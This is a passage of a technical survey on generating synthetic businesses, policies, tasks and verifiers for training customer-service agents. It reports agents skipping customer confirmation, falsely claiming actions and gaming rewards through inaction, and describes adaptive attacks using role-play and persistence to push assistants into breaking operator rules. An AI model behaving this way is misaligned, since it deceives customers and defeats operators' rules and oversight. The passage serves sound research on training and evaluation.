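The coding model receives the policy, the tool definitions and a skeleton program, and translates the rules into Python checks. The pipeline then generates tests, including some that try to violate the policy, and runs them. If a test fails, a language model attributes the failure to the tool code, the test or the test data, and the pipeline patches that part. The pipeline repeats this up to five times.

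Testing might reveal that two rules contradict each other, because no program can pass tests for both. But the diagnosis has no category for a fault in the policy, so the pipeline would probably change the code or the tests until they agreed, and the agent would still receive both rules.

AgentSkiller also joins businesses, so that a customer can book a medical appointment and file an insurance claim in one conversation. A language model merges the two policy documents, reconciling conflicts such as a strict privacy rule in one and a requirement to share data in the other. It also adds bridge rules that connect the two businesses. In Sun and colleagues' example of a bridge rule, the agent may start a payment only after the booking has reached "confirmed" status. The model keeps each tool's rules inside their markers so that a condition for one tool doesn't apply to another.

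This merger comes after the coding step, and Sun and colleagues describe no later step that rewrites the tools. The payment tool's code therefore wouldn't check bookings and would accept an early payment. The pipeline runs each planned sequence of calls before it keeps a joint task. This should reveal a merged rule that the old code contradicts, but not a bridge rule that the code ignores.

### Which generated domains have a policy at all

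EnvScaler, which also plans its rules before the code, has much shorter rulebooks. Song and colleagues report averages of 4.6 rules and 18.6 tools per domain. After training on these domains, agents improved less on τ-bench than on two other benchmarks. Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficult reasoning that τ-bench's complex rules require.

A developer could also write the code first and then have a language model describe the conditions in it. The document would match the software as long as the model read the code correctly, but it would contain only rules that the software already applies. For example, a model that read the code of τ-bench's airline domain would not find the free bag allowance, because the booking tool doesn't check it.

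Wang and colleagues don't describe an operator's policy for any of Agent World Model's 1,000 domains. They assume that the customer has already logged in, and they leave out requests that the agent should refuse. The only restrictions are technical, such as a database constraint that stops a rental from referring to a customer who doesn't exist. An agent can learn a lot about using tools in these domains, but it gets no practice following an operator's written rules.

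AgentScaler starts from programming interfaces, which describe what a tool accepts and returns but not when an operator would want an agent to use it. A policy would have to come from another source, so the number of domains in a collection is a poor guide to how many policy documents an agent will read.

### Rules that the software enforces and rules that only the agent can keep

A rule in the policy document can teach an agent very different things depending on whether the tools also apply it.

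Suppose the bicycle firm forbids renting out a bike that is in repair. An agent that ignores the rule gets an error from `start_rental`, picks another bike and completes the task. If the verifier checks only the final database, this agent scores the same as one that followed the document from the start. The task then rewards the useful skill of recovering from errors, but not reading the policy.

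Suppose the firm allows one waived late fee per customer per year, and its `waive_fee` tool accepts any request. An agent that waives a second fee in the same year gets a normal success message and a satisfied customer. The agent could only have learned from the policy document that the waiver was wrong. If the verifier compares the final database with the correct one, the agent fails, and training favours attempts that apply the rule. If the verifier doesn't check the rule, training may favour breaking it, because granting a request is often easier than explaining a refusal.

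An agent that trains only on rules that its tools enforce could also learn that any action a tool accepts must be allowed. That assumption would do no harm during training, but it would lead to mistakes when an operator's software enforces fewer rules.

The tool code probably enforces many of the generated rules, since AgentSkiller and EnvScaler both write that code from the policy. AgentSkiller keeps a task only if its planned calls run without error, so agents trained on its tasks get little practice refusing requests.

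The rule on customer confirmation is only partly enforced. If the policy requires the customer's agreement before a change, the tool gets an extra argument called `confirm`. The tool returns a preview of the change when `confirm` is false and makes the change when it is true. The agent is supposed to show the customer the preview and wait for a yes. But the tool has no access to the conversation, so an agent can set `confirm` to true without asking the customer.

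Sun and colleagues therefore have a language model read the conversations and flag missing confirmations. They rejected 4,299 episodes, which contained 9,120 faults of all kinds. Missing confirmation was the most common, at 30.5%, while invented policy rules made up 14.2%. These percentages are shares of the faults found, not rates of failure. They also overrepresent rules that the software leaves to the agent, because a tool that rejects a forbidden action leaves no violation to find. Still, the figures suggest that agents often skip a written rule when they can complete the task without following it.

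### Rulebooks with adjustable difficulty

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, avoid most mismatches between policies, tools and data by generating the policies from templates. Their program, CC-Gen, creates the database, tools and rules together, so the rules refer to data that exist and the program can calculate the correct answers.

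The drawback is a lack of realism. The records are numbered "profiles" in numbered "layers", and a typical rule sets one argument of a task to the largest of 24, 14 and attribute 7 of a layer-3 profile. An agent couldn't guess such a rule from common sense, though it could guess most of τ-bench's retail rules that way. The agent also receives one complete request instead of talking to a customer.

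CC-Gen distinguishes four kinds of complexity:

- **Environment:** the number of databases behind the tools.
- **Task:** a single number that sets both how many types of task the policy defines and how many arguments each type needs.
- **Workflow:** how deeply the policy nests its if–else conditions. At depth three, the agent may have to check a condition within a condition within a condition to calculate one argument.
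- **Query:** how many special requirements the user's request adds.

Liu and colleagues didn't control query complexity in their experiments. Environment complexity made little difference, as Qwen3-8B solved 91% of tasks with three databases and 88% with ten. The other two kinds made a large difference. The table gives success rates in percent for two of the five models they tested:

| Model | Workflow depth | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | 8 tasks | 12 tasks |
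|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 83 | 82 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 79 | 62 | 47 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 68 | 53 | 42 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 84 | 75 | 71 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 58 | 35 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 64 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Each figure comes from a single run, which may explain why, with three tasks, Claude did better at depth three than at depth two. The models are also older, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores.

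Some of the decline from left to right occurs because a task is complete only if every argument is correct. An agent that gets each argument right 88% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 68% of three-argument tasks but only 22% of twelve-argument tasks. Longer policies can also make individual rules harder to apply. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-8B at depth two, the share of correct arguments fell from 88% with three tasks to 30% with twelve.

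Nesting conditions can therefore increase a rulebook's difficulty more than adding databases can. EnvScaler's average of 4.6 rules doesn't measure nesting, because one rule can contain a tree of exceptions.

### Training one policy into the model

Liu and colleagues built CC-Gen because they want an agent to know one operator's policy so well that it no longer needs the text. This is almost the opposite of the goal of developers who want agents to read any policy. Liu and colleagues say that real policy prompts can already reach about 50,000 tokens, all of which the model has to process for every request. Their method replaces the document with a short identifier, which shortens the input by up to 97.3%.

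The method, Category-Aware Policy Continued Pretraining (CAP-CPT), first has a language model sort the policy's statements into facts, general behaviour, simple conditions and complex conditions. The model then generates training data for each category. For a fact, such as how long refunds take, it writes paraphrases and questions with answers. For a rule of behaviour, it writes examples of an agent acting correctly. For conditions, it invents thousands of cases and works out the result of each, such as the baggage fee for a particular passenger.

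The model learns to predict every token of this material, including the questions. It is then trained with SFT on up to 30,000 worked episodes in which the identifier replaces the policy.

Liu and colleagues also tested what happened when the policy changed. In one test they put an entirely new policy in the prompt, and in another they kept the identifier and listed the rules that had changed. These are the results for Qwen3-32B at workflow depth three with five tasks, after training on 30,000 episodes:

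| Test | Before training, policy in prompt | SFT alone | CAP-CPT and SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks under the learned policy | 53% | 36% | 47% |
| Tasks after some rules changed | 53% | 0% | 25% |
| Tasks under an entirely new policy | 53% | 0% | 5% |
| Questions about the learned policy (score out of 100) | 76 | 0 | 13 |
| General instruction following | 44% | 45% | 43% |

CAP-CPT helped the model learn the policy, and it helped the older Qwen2.5-32B even more. That model solved 1% of these tasks with the document in its prompt and 85% after both stages of training.

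Qwen3-32B, however, largely lost the ability to follow a different policy, though it could still follow general instructions about as well as before. With CAP-CPT and 1,000 SFT episodes, it scored 59 on questions about the learned policy, compared with 13 after 30,000. Liu and colleagues suspect that SFT hard-codes solutions to the tasks without teaching the rules behind them.

This loss is more severe than it would be in ordinary agent training because Liu and colleagues removed the policy text from the SFT episodes. An agent that trains with its policy in the prompt at least has the chance to use it. Liu and colleagues expect that adding examples of changed policies to the training data would help. Rule randomization applies that idea throughout training.

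### Behavioural rules for 30 industries

An operator's policy also covers what an assistant may talk about. A school might forbid its assistant to edit students' essays, although most models would do so if a student asked. Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA generate policies of this kind in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (2025), for assistants that have no tools or databases.

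They start with 30 industries from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics list. For each one, GPT-4.1 proposes three to five kinds of risk, such as how exposed the assistant is to the public or how much it may decide by itself, and divides each into levels. It then describes ten uses of an assistant in that industry and assigns them risk levels. In legal services, an assistant that explains court procedure to the public gets tighter limits than one that helps lawyers with research. Finally, GPT-4.1 writes lists of allowed and prohibited behaviour for each use, which gives 300 policies.

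Starting a policy from risk levels gives two businesses in the same industry different rules, with a stated reason for the difference. Varshney and colleagues report high ratings for the policies' realism, but GPT-4.1 both wrote the policies and rated them.

Without a database, many plausible rules are impossible to check. For example, an assistant can't know whether a doctor has authorized it to give medical advice. AgentSkiller would change such a rule to fit the database. Varshney and colleagues instead drop any rule that a judge couldn't verify from the conversation alone, which leaves 1,100 prohibitions.

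They tested six models in three ways. The simplest test was a single prohibited request. In the scripted conversations, two to four allowed requests came before a prohibited one on a related subject. In the adaptive conversations, one language model planned how to lead the assistant into breaking a rule, and another carried out the plan over as many as seven turns, adjusting to each reply. The table gives the percentage of clear violations:

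| Model | Single request, no policy | Single request, with policy | Scripted conversation | Adaptive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 84.4 |

Adding the policy to the prompt greatly reduced violations, so the models did use the document. A few harmless turns before the prohibited request made little difference to most models, but violations rose when the user kept working towards one. Low violation rates in the easier tests didn't predict resistance to a persistent user. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o mini both broke the rules in 0.3% of scripted conversations, but their violation rates differed by a factor of two in the adaptive ones.

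The adaptive figures aren't directly comparable with the others because Varshney and colleagues gave the attacker five strategies for each rule and counted the rule as broken if any of them worked. If every attempt had the same chance of success, GPT-4o's 25.1% would correspond to about 6% per conversation, and Qwen3-8B's 84.4% to about 31%. The true averages would be higher if some rules were much easier to break than others.

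The judging adds further uncertainty. Two people checked which replies broke a rule in a small sample of GPT-4o's adaptive conversations. They agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.73 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but their agreement with the judging model was only 0.51.

Role-play and requests for simulated documents were among the most effective strategies against GPT-4o. No software prevented these assistants from violating policy, so a persistent user only had to persuade the model. A generated business with a `waive_fee` tool that accepts any request has the same weakness, but training will expose it only if some simulated customers keep arguing after the agent refuses.

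## Creating tasks and scoring them when every domain has different rules

A generated business needs tasks as well as a policy document, and every task needs a correct answer. People wrote the answers for τ-bench, but a pipeline with hundreds of businesses has to produce them automatically, and an answer that is right under one business's rules may be wrong under another's.

### Where the answers come from

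Suppose customer C5 of the bicycle-rental firm wants to return bike B4 after renting it for three hours at $5 an hour. A pipeline can determine whether an agent handled this correctly by running a known solution, writing checks on the final database, or asking a language model to judge.

*ScaleEnv* (Tu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds each task from its solution. A language model writes a short program of tool calls, and the pipeline creates a starting database on which the program can run. After the program runs, the pipeline stores the final database as the answer, and a language model writes a customer request that fits the solution. The pipeline also adds unrelated records, so the agent has to pick out the right ones.

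An agent's database will rarely match the stored one in every cell. Tu and colleagues therefore ignore generated ID numbers and optional columns, require exact matches for critical values such as prices and times, and compare descriptive text only by meaning. For the bicycle firm, the $15 charge would have to match exactly, but a note about a scratched frame could use different words.

This method accepts any sequence of actions that produces the stored result, but it rejects every other result, even a valid one. If a customer asks for any city bike and two are available, an agent fails if it rents the one that isn't in the stored result. Running the reference solution also shows only that the tools allow it, not that it follows the policy. The firm's `waive_fee` tool accepts every request, so a reference solution could waive a second late fee in one year without causing an error, even though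 the policy forbids it.

*Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant for existing software. An agent explores the software, then a language model writes a request for something the agent achieved. The pipeline restores the starting state and keeps the task only if a second run reaches the same result. The second run gets guidance drawn from the first, so its success doesn't prove that the request alone contains enough information to complete the task.

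In EnvScaler, a language model writes the starting records, then a task, then a checklist with a small function to test each item. For the bike return, the functions might check that rental R31 has an end time, the charge is $15 and B4 is available. Checks like these can accept either city bike. But they test only the items on the checklist, so an agent that also closed another customer's rental could still get full marks.

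Song and colleagues score a task by the share of checks passed, while Yuan and colleagues require every check to pass. Partial credit lets a model learn from tasks it can't yet complete, but it can also reward doing nothing. If C5 wanted to return B4 and keep a second bike, a fourth check might confirm that the second rental is still open. That check would pass from the start, so an idle agent would score 25%.

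The third method uses a language model as a judge. In Agent World Model, code extracts the relevant database changes, and the model bases its verdict on those changes and the transcript. Wang and colleagues chose this method because fixed checks can give wrong results when a tool times out or updates only some of the records. A judge can also assess how an agent explained a refusal, but it makes mistakes too.

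The quality of generated verifiers varies widely, even when the same model writes them. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had the model GLM-5.2 write verifiers for 58 τ²-bench tasks through eight different coding-agent programs. They compared the verdicts with the benchmark's official ones on 166 attempts, including incomplete and empty ones. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 for seven standard programs and reached 0.79 for their own, Veritas. Veritas gives the model a description of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of domain rules and advice on writing checks. If the database and the agent's claims disagree, the verifier must go by the database.

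The 0.79 is probably optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues developed Veritas on these tasks. On two benchmarks of command-line tasks that they never used for tuning, Veritas scored 0.47 and 0.55, while the best standard programs scored 0.39 and 0.47. Apart from cases with no working verifier, the standard programs' verifiers erred mostly by rejecting correct solutions, which in RL discourages behaviour the developer wants.

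### An acceptance test for tasks

A pipeline can catch many faulty tasks by running the verifier twice, once on the starting state and once on the state after the reference solution. It keeps the task only if the verifier rejects the first state and accepts the second. *FACET* (2026) applies this test to command-line tasks and uses a clean copy of the environment for each run, so that one run can't affect the other.

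These examples from the bicycle firm show what the test catches and misses:

| Fault | v(s₀) | v(s*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier checks that B7 is available, which it already was | 1 | 1 | Discard |
| The verifier checks rental R13 instead of R31 | 0 | 0 | Discard |
| The reference solution tries to rent a bike that is in repair | 0 | 0 | Discard |
| The verifier checks R31's end time but not its charge | 0 | 1 | Keep |
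| The customer wants any city bike, but the verifier demands B7 | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| The solution and the verifier both allow a second fee waiver | 0 | 1 | Keep |

The test misses the last three faults because it covers only two final states. An agent that entered the wrong charge, or rented a different city bike, would reveal the fourth or fifth fault. The sixth is harder to find because the same misreading of the policy produced both the solution and the verifier, so someone has to audit the rules that both were based on.

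A badly written check can also pass because of records that existed before the episode. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of a request to save something to an existing list, where an old row can satisfy the check. Its verifiers therefore compare the final state with the starting state and count only rows added during the episode.

More trial attempts make the test stronger. For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues remove the last database change from an agent's run to produce an almost correct attempt. They also delete checks from a verifier to see whether any verdicts change. If deleting a check changes no verdicts, the attempts were too easy to show whether that check matters.

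*CrossEnv* (2026) adds a filter in which an agent attempts each task five times, and the task is kept only if at least two attempts succeed. This should remove many requests that leave out necessary information, but it also removes hard tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has only a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five independent attempts, so the pipeline would discard about three-quarters of such tasks. The filter also does little to expose a verifier that is too lenient, because such a verifier makes it easier for a task to pass.

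### When the correct answer is no

Suppose C5 had a late fee waived in March and asks for another waiver in June. The policy allows one per year, so the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. The correct final state s* is the same as the initial state s₀, so a verifier that examines only the database cannot fail s₀ and pass s*. A pipeline that applied the acceptance test to every task would therefore discard every pure refusal. If it kept these tasks and scored only the database, an agent that did nothing would get full marks on them.

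Extra checks can separate a correct refusal from inaction:

| What the agent does | Database unchanged | Looked up earlier waivers | Said the fee stands | Gave the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never replies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refuses immediately, with no reason | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Looks up the waivers, then says the firm never waives fees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Looks up the waivers, then falsely says it has waived the fee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
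| Looks up the waivers and explains the refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waives the fee without looking | No | No | No | No |

The database check distinguishes only the last row from the rest. A program can confirm the lookup from the tool-call log, but the agent could still have ignored the result. The last two checks require reading the agent's messages, usually with a language model. With these checks in place, the acceptance test works again if the pipeline runs it on whole episodes. The test requires that an empty episode fail and that a reference conversation with a proper refusal pass.

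A developer can also make inaction fail without judging any messages. One way is to pair the task with another in which C5 makes the same request but has had no waiver that year. The agent should waive the fee in the second task, so an agent that always refuses, or never acts, passes only one of the two. The other way is to combine a forbidden request with an allowed one. If C5 wants to return a bike and have the fee waived, the correct database contains the return but not the waiver, so an idle agent fails. Neither design tests whether the agent explained its refusal honestly.

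### Building refusals from the policy

Agent World Model leaves refusals out, and AgentSkiller's filter favours requests that its tools can complete. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, a project at the software company SAP, generate them deliberately from an existing policy document:

1. A language model extracts rules from the policy, and the pipeline keeps the five most important.
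2. The pipeline samples a sequence of tools and a combination of rules for the customer's request to challenge. Five rules give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, including the empty one, and a language model removes any that are contradictory.
3. A model that can query the database finds records that fit. For a refused cancellation, it needs a booking that really doesn't qualify.
4. A language model writes the request and a list of assertions about what the agent should do.
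5. The pipeline checks that the facts match the database and that the expected response is possible. For a refusal, the records must support the reason.

In one task, Olivia Parker wants to cancel a return flight and asks about compensation. Her economy ticket has no insurance and was booked more than 24 hours ago, and she is only a regular member. The assertions require the agent to identify her, refuse both requests and explain why, so an agent that did nothing would meet none of them.

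To test the first step, Abichandani and colleagues listed 63 rules by hand from the policies of three benchmarks. The model extracted 74 rules, of which 94.6% were correct, and it found 92.1% of the handwritten ones. One incorrect rule barred passengers from exceeding their free bag allowance, although the airline allows extra bags for $50 each. A task based on that rule could teach an agent to refuse passengers who want to pay for extra bags, even if the task's records were genuine.

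For training, they generated 15 tasks per benchmark and had GPT-5.4 attempt each one eight times. They then trained six smaller models on the successful episodes using SFT. The table shows average progress on ten held-out τ²-bench airline tasks, where 1 means an agent met every assertion in every attempt. TaskBench is an earlier method that builds tasks from tool sequences without targeting policy violations.

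| Model | Untrained | Human-written tasks | TaskBench | EDGEGEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-4-e4b | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-4-e2b | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

EDGEGEN improved average progress for all six models on all three benchmarks. That consistency is some evidence of a real improvement, but many of the gains are small and each test has only 10 to 15 tasks. Training and test tasks also use the same airline policy, so the results don't show that a model would refuse correctly under another operator's rules.

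Training on tasks with more violations didn't help. When Abichandani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on tasks with a single violation, its best progress over eight attempts rose from 0.35 to 0.67. It was 0.24 after training on tasks with two violations and 0.38 with three. These large differences are probably partly noise, because there were so few test tasks. In a separate test with 21 airline tasks, two models did best after training on 30 generated tasks and worse after 60.

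The scores are also doubtful. People checked ten airline episodes that the GPT-4.1 judge had marked as fully successful, and only six were correct. Of the other four, two had loose assertions, one had a task with a missing detail, and one was misjudged. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of phone-assistant tasks, four of ten were correct. These samples are tiny, but the training data passed through the same kind of filter, so the models probably learned from some faulty episodes.

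Abichandani and colleagues also used the tasks to improve an agent's prompt and tool descriptions without training the model. A second model proposed changes, and they kept the version that scored best. With ten human-written tasks, the prompt for Gemma-4-e4b became a 36-line checklist that included the airline's cancellation rules. None of those tasks involved refusing compensation or checking a customer's false claim. With ten EDGEGEN tasks, seven of which covered those situations, the prompt became a four-step procedure in which the agent checks the policy before making changes.

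Average progress rose from 0.43 to 0.51 with the checklist and to 0.56 with the procedure, but for GPT-5.4 the human-written tasks worked slightly better, at 0.83 against 0.80. The procedure seems better suited to an operator whose rules change. However, the EDGEGEN version also copied the airline's four cancellation conditions into a tool description, where they would be out of date once the airline changed them.

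### Penalties for breaking rules along the way

An agent can reach the correct final database and still break the policy, for example by cancelling a booking before the customer agrees. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds penalties for such steps. Before each action takes effect, a program compares it with the current state. If the action breaks a rule, training applies a penalty λ to the part of the model's output that produced it. If the action meets a requirement, such as looking up a record before changing it, training adds a credit β. The usual outcome score still applies.

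These signals can also help when every attempt gets the same final score, which otherwise leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Li and Shi write the combined reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome and Φ measures how well the agent followed the procedure. Within a group of attempts at one task,

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ).

If all eight attempts fail, O is 0 for each one, so the first and last terms disappear. The model can still learn from the remaining term if some attempts followed the procedure better than others.

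But the easiest way to avoid penalties may be to stop acting, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. When they trained a model to prove theorems using only penalties for errors, its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. They therefore recommend keeping the outcome reward and penalizing specific actions, but never a lack of progress. They also recommend giving credit for the correct action and including a few demonstrations so that the model tries that action at all.

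Penalties can work well when combined with the outcome reward. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, they reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Success rates were about equal but low, at 12% without penalties and 10% with them, so it is unclear how the method would affect a more capable agent.

Customer service was harder. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B on τ-bench-style airline tasks with four versions of the reward:

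| Reward | Example of a rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | None | Training reward rose from 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Outcome and generic rules | Confirm before making a call | The agent soon stopped making risky calls |
| Outcome and procedures from the policy | Look up a reservation before changing it | No collapse, but no better on average than outcome only |
| Outcome and conditions from the policy | Don't change a basic economy reservation | Training reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 |

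The generic rules had little to do with completing the task, so the agent could satisfy them by avoiding any call that might break one. The policy's procedures encouraged useful work, because an agent can't change a reservation correctly without looking it up. Li and Shi think rewards based on these procedures didn't beat the outcome reward because the procedures specify which changes are allowed, but not which of them the customer wants.

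These figures are rewards during training, not scores on held-out tasks. Comparing them shows how much the penalties reduced task success, but not how many violations they prevented. τ-bench's score ignores whether the customer confirmed a change, so an agent could become much more careful about confirmation without earning a higher outcome reward.

Refusal tasks can make the inaction trap worse. If 20% of training tasks are refusals and the verifier checks only the database, an agent that never acts would score 0.20, more than twice the 0.09 at which Li and Shi's model started. It would also never be penalized for a forbidden action. The checks that separate refusal from inaction therefore matter most early in training, when the agent still fails most tasks that require a change.

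Li and Shi also had the model judge its own airline episodes. Its judgments predicted failures much better than the policy's checkable conditions, with an F1 score of 0.63 against 0.23. But when they used the same judgments as a training reward, the model's task reward fell to zero. A judge that is useful for finding bad episodes may still be a poor reward, because training pushes the model towards any behavior the judge wrongly scores well.

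### Customers who press for an exception

A customer who accepts the first refusal barely tests the agent. In the late-fee task, the developer could instruct the model playing C5 to complain, then claim that another employee promised a waiver, and give up only after three refusals. An agent that gives in and waives the fee will change the database, so even a simple verifier can detect the failure.

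The customer may also be wrong about the facts. In one EDGEGEN task, Monica Reed says her flight has already departed or been badly disrupted, and wants to cancel and rebook. But the flight's status is "available". The agent has to look this up and must not act on her claim.

This works only if the simulated customer follows its instructions. Its mistakes affect the agent's score in several ways:

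| Customer's mistake | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Stops arguing after the first refusal | An agent that would have given in later passes |
| Gives the wrong rental number | The agent changes the wrong record and fails |
| Adds a request that isn't in the instructions | The agent grants it under the policy, but the database no longer matches |
| Ends the conversation before the agent can act | The agent fails an unfinished task |

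The last mistake can occur in EnvScaler's conversations, where the simulated customer decides when the task is complete. A correct refusal can also be marked as a failure if the agent offers a compromise. For example, if the agent offers C5 a discount that the policy allows and C5 accepts, the database changes, and a verifier that requires an unchanged database fails the agent.

Even rare mistakes can distort RL. Suppose an agent handles a task correctly in all eight attempts, but the customer's mistakes turn 5% of successes into failures. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. GRPO typically subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. With seven scores of 1 and one of 0, the failed attempt gets about −2.65 and each of the others gets about +0.38. Training then pushes strongly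 against correct behaviour. Without the customer's mistake, all eight scores would have been equal and the group would have had no effect on the model. Errors in simulated tools can mislead training in the same way.

Song and colleagues avoid the problem in RL by giving the agent the complete request at the start, with no simulated customer. They use conversations only to collect episodes for SFT. This makes the scores more reliable, but the agent gets no RL practice at sticking to a refusal under pressure.

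A developer who keeps the simulated customer can have another model check each transcript against the customer's instructions and discard episodes where the customer didn't follow them. The check has to include successful episodes as well as failed ones. Checking only failures removes cases where the customer's mistake hurt the agent but keeps those where the customer gave up too soon, so training still rewards agents that would have broken the rule if the customer had persisted.

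## Randomizing the rules so that they must be read

When the rules are randomized, an agent that relies on remembered rules fails some of its tasks. The number it fails depends on which rules the developer draws and which requests the customers make.

### The best score an agent can get without reading

Let θ stand for the rule parameters of one episode, such as the refund window, and d(θ) for the policy text that states them. Let s be the situation, meaning everything else the agent can find out, including the customer's request and the records. The correct action, a*(s, θ), depends on both the situation and the rules.

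An agent that ignores d(θ) has to choose its action from s alone. Its best choice is the action that is correct under the largest share of the possible rules. Its average score therefore can't exceed

B = average over s of [ max over a of P(a*(s, θ) = a) ],

where P is the probability over the developer's random draws of θ. With one fixed rulebook, each situation has one action that is always correct, so B is 100% and training gives no extra reward for reading.

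Suppose a shop's refund window is equally likely to be 7, 14, 30 or 60 days, and customers ask for refunds on five different days:

| Day of request | 7-day window | 14-day window | 30-day window | 60-day window | Best guess | Score of that guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refund | 100% |
| 10 | Refuse | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refund | 75% |
| 20 | Refuse | Refuse | Refund | Refund | Either | 50% |
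| 45 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refund | Refuse | 75% |
| 90 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | 100% |

A request rewards reading only if the possible rules give different answers to it. If all five days are equally common, B is 80% and an agent that reads perfectly scores 100%, so reading adds only 20 points. The requests on days 5 and 90 contribute nothing to that difference, because all four windows give the same answer on each of those days. If the developer keeps only days 10, 20 and 45, B falls to 67% and reading adds 33 points.

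Adding more values doesn't achieve this on its own. If the window is equally likely to be any number of days from 1 to 60, and so is the day of the request, B is still 75%. But if the developer first draws the window and then places the request one day before or one day after the deadline, with equal probability, B falls to about 52%. A request on day 20 then comes from either a 21-day window or a 19-day window, and the agent can't tell which without the document. (Because the day now depends on the window, P has to be the probability given s.)

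Rules that set an amount can bring B below 50%, which a yes-or-no decision can't do. If the bicycle-rental firm's late fee is equally likely to be any of ten amounts, an agent that doesn't read the rules charges the right one 10% of the time. Combining rules also lowers B. If a task needs two independent decisions and the agent can guess each one correctly 67% of the time, it gets both right only 44% of the time.

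Randomizing a rule forces the agent to read the policy document only if the document is the agent's sole source for that rule. If the refund tool also enforces the refund window, an agent can attempt every refund, let the tool reject the late ones, and score 100% without reading the policy, unless the verifier fails any episode with a forbidden attempt. An agent can also skip the policy if each shop name always appears with the same window, because it can learn the window from the name.

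*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem in meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new task from a few examples. These examples correspond to the policy document. In one task, the model estimates how far an object in a picture has turned from its standard position. It can work out the standard position from the examples, but if there are few objects in training, it can memorize the position for each one instead. It then does well without the examples and fails on a new object.

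Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as I(ŷ; D | x, w) = 0, where ŷ is the model's prediction, D the examples, x the new input and w the model's weights. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that once the input and the weights are known, the examples have no further influence on the prediction. For an agent, D would be the policy text and ŷ the action.

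The usual remedy is to make the training tasks "mutually exclusive", so that no single model can solve them all without the examples. In image classification, developers do this by shuffling the labels for each task. For cases where shuffling makes no sense, Yin and colleagues propose penalizing the amount of task information that the model stores in its weights. They tested this penalty on small regression and image problems, not on language models.

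### What a developer can randomize

A refund window is only one of the things that can differ between operators. The bicycle firm's policy could vary in at least six ways:

| What changes | Example | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The firm allows two waived late fees a year instead of one | Remembering a number |
| Presence of a rule | The firm drops its limit of one open rental per customer | Applying a rule that this firm doesn't have |
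| Order of steps | The agent must quote the charge before ending the rental, not after | Repeating a fixed routine |
| Tool and argument names | `end_rental` becomes `close_hire` | Calling tools from memory, or recognizing the firm by its tools |
| Wording | "14 days" becomes "two weeks", and the rules appear in a different order | Looking for a familiar phrase in a familiar place |
| Identifiers | Approved reply 12 becomes reply 31 | Remembering which number suits which situation |

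Changing the values in a rule, adding or removing a rule, or reordering steps can change the correct outcome, so it can lower B. Rewording a rule can't lower B, because an agent that never reads the document isn't affected by its wording. Varied wording does help an agent that already reads the document to handle documents by different writers. New tool names and identifiers force an agent to read the tool schemas or the list of replies, but the agent can still ignore the operator's rules. A developer could therefore randomize names, wording and identifiers in every episode and still leave the reward for reading the rules at zero.

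*Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) varies most of these things at once to train a debt-collection agent. This exposes the agent to many differences but doesn't show which ones matter.

*Wayfinder* (Romero and Karypis, 2026) randomizes identifiers. It uses RL to train a model to choose which document collections an agent should search. It replaces the collections' names with numbers and reshuffles the numbers for every attempt, so the model can't learn that medical questions always belong to, say, collection 7. Instead, the model has to use a record of the documents the agent previously cited from each collection.

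They also trained a version without this change. The scores below are F1 scores for choosing the right collections in held-out environments:

| Dataset | Training environments | Names kept | Names hidden and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 1 | 45.4 | 50.7 |
| FEVER | 12 | 68.4 | 67.9 |

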